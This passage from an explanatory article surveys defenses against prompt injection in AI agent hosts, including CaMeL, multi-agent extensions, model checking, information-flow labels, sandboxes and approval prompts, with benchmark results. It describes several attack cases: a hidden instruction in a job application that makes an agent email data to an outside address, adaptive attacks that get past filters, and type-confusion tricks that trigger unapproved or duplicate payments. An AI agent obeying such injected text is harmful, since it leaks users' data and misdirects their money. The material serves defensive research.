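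CaMeL did much worse on *AgentDyn* (2026), a benchmark that tested ten defenses on less predictable tasks. In some of them, for example, an agent has to request a one-time password by email partway through. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports that no attack succeeded against CaMeL there, but that CaMeL also completed no tasks with any model. *AutoDojo* left CaMeL out of its own tests on these tasks because CaMeL needs extensive policies for each set of tools. Missing policies may therefore explain part of the result, but anyone who uses CaMeL has to write them.

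### Are the attacks in these tests strong enough?

Narisetty and colleagues object that most of these benchmarks use fixed attacks written before the defense existed. For most of twelve earlier defenses, which relied on training models or filtering text, the reported attack success rate was near zero. When researchers designed attacks against each defense, most of the defenses failed more than 90% of the time.

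A rule in ordinary code should be harder to get around than a filter, because the attacker has to find a harmful call that the rule permits. Narisetty and colleagues tested this with Progent, a system that checks each tool call against rules about permitted tools and arguments. On a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack adapted to Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. These results are encouraging but limited, since they cover one attack template on one weak model.

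### When one agent calls another

A host may also connect agents to one another and present each as a tool. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that CaMeL's protection can fail in this arrangement even if every agent uses it.

In one demonstration, a user asks a coordinating agent to send a summary of job applications to a colleague named Julie. A database agent fetches the applications, one of which contains a hidden instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent never reads the text, but its program inserts the summary into a request to a notification agent. The notification agent treats the request as coming from its user, reads the hidden instruction and includes the extra email in its plan.

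The uniform call interface directly causes this failure, because calls to tools and agents both look like functions with a string argument, even though an ordinary tool's argument is data and an agent's is text it will obey. The multi-CaMeL extension gives each agent call two arguments, one for instructions, which may not depend on any tool result, and one for data, which the receiving agent's planning model can't see.

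They compared the systems on a version of AgentDojo with several agents, using 949 attack cases for each model and setting:

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The newer models resisted almost all of these attacks without help, so CaMeL had little left to improve. Its guarantee is more valuable against attacks not yet in any benchmark. The researchers set no policies on data in these tests, so the results cover hijacked plans but not false values such as a wrong payee.

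On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures occurred because a task turned out, partway through, to need a step that the agent's program didn't contain. In other cases, an agent received data for a slightly different machine or period than it had requested, and its program continued without detecting the mismatch.

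CaMeL's planning model also has to write code that processes a result before it has information about the result's format. Peters-Gill and colleagues therefore added a full description of the output to every tool. Output schemas are optional in MCP, so a host using CaMeL with arbitrary servers would often lack this information.

CaMeL's interpreter can also assign a wrong label. Suppose a program sets `payee` to "Harbour Dental" and changes it only if an invitation contains a new name for the practice. If the invitation contains no new name, the interpreter may label `payee` as trusted, even though its value depended on the untrusted invitation. Multi-CaMeL inherits this flaw.

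### Checking a plan before it runs

Because CaMeL's plan is a program, a host can examine it before calling any tools. Nikolaou and colleagues' extension, CaMeLoT, converts the program into a model of all the paths it could take, then uses a *model checker*, software that searches those paths for violations of set rules. A rule might forbid any payment whose recipient or amount depends on untrusted data. If the checker finds a path that breaks a rule, it returns that path to the planning model, which can repair the plan, for instance by adding an approval step.

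CaMeLoT can also enforce rules about a whole task, for example that every ticket the agent opens must eventually be closed. CaMeL's policies apply to one call at a time and can't easily express such rules.

A check before the run has no access to what the tools will return. It can't determine whether Tuesday's calendar entries come from the user or a stranger, so it has to treat them as untrusted or leave the decision to CaMeL's checks during the run. It also simplifies loops, which can cause it to reject some safe plans.

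### The host's own code can be confused too

All these designs rely on the host's code, which often includes libraries from other developers. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026) use an MCP host as an example of what can go wrong. In simplified form, their host runs an action that the user has approved and passes the result to a function from outside:

```
run_approved(approval, send_to_chat):
    if approval is already used: stop
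    result  = execute(the approved action)
    receipt = send_to_chat(result)       # supplied by outside code
    mark approval as used
    return receipt
```

An attacker could supply the host's own `execute` function as `send_to_chat`. The host would execute whatever action the tool's result proposed, without a separate approval. The attacker could instead supply a function that calls `run_approved` again before the host marks the approval as used, and the host would make two payments to the dentist when the user had approved only one.

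Ren and colleagues call such attacks *type confusion*, because the attacker supplies a value that doesn't behave as its declared type requires. Since outside code may misreport the type, the host indicates to each function it calls whether the call comes from a trusted context. A call through a function supplied by an outsider counts as untrusted, so `execute` rejects it. A lock prevents the second attack by rejecting calls back into trusted code while the first call is still running.

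A proof verified with the proof-checking software Lean shows that these checks leave an attacker who lies about types no more powerful than one who obeys the rules. The proof covers integrity but not confidentiality, and applies to a small programming language used as a model. The MCP host appears in an appendix as an illustration, so the work doesn't show that any existing host has this flaw.

### Simpler measures

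A host can also limit damage without tracking labels through every step.

| Measure | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| A separate context for each server | A server's definition or result directly changing calls to another server | Hostile text in a value that the host passes between contexts |
| Results restricted to fixed types | Instructions in a result | A false value of the right type |
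| Narrow, short-lived permissions | Calls outside the permission or after it expires | Misuse within the permission |
| Withdrawing tools once the model reads untrusted text | Later calls to those tools | Attacks in tool definitions |
| A sandbox for a local server | Access to other files and programs | Misuse of data the server needs for its work |
| Limits on network addresses | Transfers to any other address | Transfers through a permitted address |

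With separate contexts, the model that writes the payment never receives the definition of `search_notes`. But if the host copies a free-text answer from one context into the other, it can copy a hidden instruction too, as in the job application example.

Restricting results to fixed types closes most of that gap. If `search_notes` may return only a number for the amount, it cannot return a sentence about whom to pay, though it can still return 400.00 instead of 40.00. FIDES lets a host include the type in the label, so a rule can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted email but reject free text. Such an answer carries only one bit, but that bit can matter if the question is whether to pay. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their main tests because few AgentDojo tasks needed it.

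A narrow permission might allow one payment of up to 40 euros to Harbour Dental within five minutes, much like the `payer` object in E. The host has to get those details from a trusted source first. But if the user says only "pay the dentist", the host gets the payee and amount from the calendar and notes, which may contain text written by a stranger.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) analyzes the effect of withdrawing tools. Its proof compares an agent with an ideal version that follows the same plan but never obeys untrusted text. If, by the first untrusted read, the host has permanently removed every tool that an injected instruction could call, the real agent leaks nothing that the ideal one wouldn't. If the host waits until the agent has read both a hostile email and a secret, an injected call can send the secret out before the host removes the tools.

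The proof assumes a fixed plan in which each injected instruction makes a single call. It therefore doesn't cover ordinary MCP agents, in which the model chooses each next step, or attacks that cause harm without leaking data, such as paying the wrong person. The measure can also prevent useful work. An assistant that has to read an untrusted note before it pays would lose access to `send_payment` after reading the note and couldn't make the payment. Dongol points out that a host that denies every call would also pass this security test, so developers have to measure task completion separately.

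A sandbox that gave `search_notes` access only to the notes folder would stop it from reading the user's tax records. Restricting which network addresses a tool can contact would add little protection against the fake email package `postmark-mcp`, because it sent copies of users' emails through Postmark, which the restriction would have to allow.

Developers can also sandbox the agent itself. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) places an agent in a compartment controlled by seL4, a small operating system core, and gives each tool its own channel. The agent can use only the channels that the system grants it. The researchers ran AgentDojo's banking and chat tasks, and also replaced the agent with a script to simulate an attacker with full control of it. The script tests the barrier independently of how well a model resists prompt injection.

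### What strict labels cost

Some tasks require an agent to follow instructions in untrusted text, such as a to-do list in a colleague's email or an installation guide on a website. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests that the host could apply less strict labels to authenticated sources, such as signed documentation. But signatures can't help with most emails and web pages.

The same paper describes "label explosion", in which labels spread until they cover everything and no longer help the host decide. Variables slow this down, but add work for the model and the host. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) warns that this overhead makes the method less practical for agents that must respond quickly. Another option is to block only the calls that break the label rules. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), an agent can therefore keep calling tools after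 it has read untrusted text, whereas Willison's quarantined model can't call any.

Labels can also be wrong from the start. Hosts usually treat the user's own message as trusted, but the user may have pasted in text from a hostile website. Narisetty and colleagues report that in the deployed form of FIDES, data without a label counts as trusted, so one forgotten label removes the protection. MCP has no standard field for a text's author, so a host often has to guess the first label from the tool that returned the text.

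When a call breaks a rule but might still be what the user wants, the host can ask. Kolluri and colleagues measured how many approvals different agents need. Their own agent, Prudentia, builds on FIDES and tells the planning model about the labels and rules, so that it can choose a plan that complies with them. These are the results on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Agent | Approvals across all completed tasks | Tasks completed without any approval |
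|---|---|---|
| No labels, asks before every action with consequences | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Labels on the whole context | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

A host that uses labels thus asks for fewer approvals than one that asks about every such action, but more than one that never asks. This comparison assumes that users approve harmless calls and stop every attack, but studies of approval prompts contradict that assumption. If people approve less carefully after many prompts, asking less often could improve security.

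Prudentia can also prompt the user to *endorse* a text, which makes it trusted. For an email with ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten separate approvals. But if the email also contains a hidden eleventh instruction and the user overlooks it, the endorsement covers that too, and the host won't prompt the user again before the agent carries it out.

An approval should cover as little as possible. Dongol describes an agent that may send one message after the user approves a reply. If the approval applies to any use of the tool, an injected call can use up the approval by sending private data, and the host then blocks the reply the user wanted. If the approval applies only to the exact text of the reply, an injected call can send only that text. Even then, an attacker who observes when the message arrives may learn whether the private data matched the reply.

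### Why browsers had an easier problem

Web browsers also run code from parties that don't trust each other. Under the *same-origin policy*, a browser identifies a page's origin by its protocol, host name and port, and stops scripts from one origin from reading another origin's data. A shopping site open in one tab can't read the user's email in another. A site can name other origins that may read its data, much like the list of readers in a confidentiality label. The browser enforces these rules itself, so they don't depend on the page's code following them.

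A host could treat each MCP server as an origin and give it a separate context. However, most web pages work without data from other sites, while an assistant often exists to move data between services. Maloyan and Namiot's agents completed far fewer tasks when no data could pass between servers.

An origin also identifies the site that delivered a text, which may not be its author. The web had this problem with *cross-site scripting*, where a stranger's comment contained code that ran with the site's permissions. Narisetty and colleagues note that websites limited the problem by encoding outside text so that browsers wouldn't run it, and by restricting where code could come from. This works because browsers can use formal rules to tell code from text. Natural language has no such rules, so a host can't make a GitHub issue safe by encoding it.

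Finally, the same-origin policy limits reading more than sending. A hostile page could traditionally make a browser send a request to the user's bank with the user's login cookie, even though the page couldn't read the reply. Browsers and websites had to add separate protections against such requests. The dentist's payment carries the same risk, since an attacker who gets the host to send 400 euros doesn't need to read the reply.
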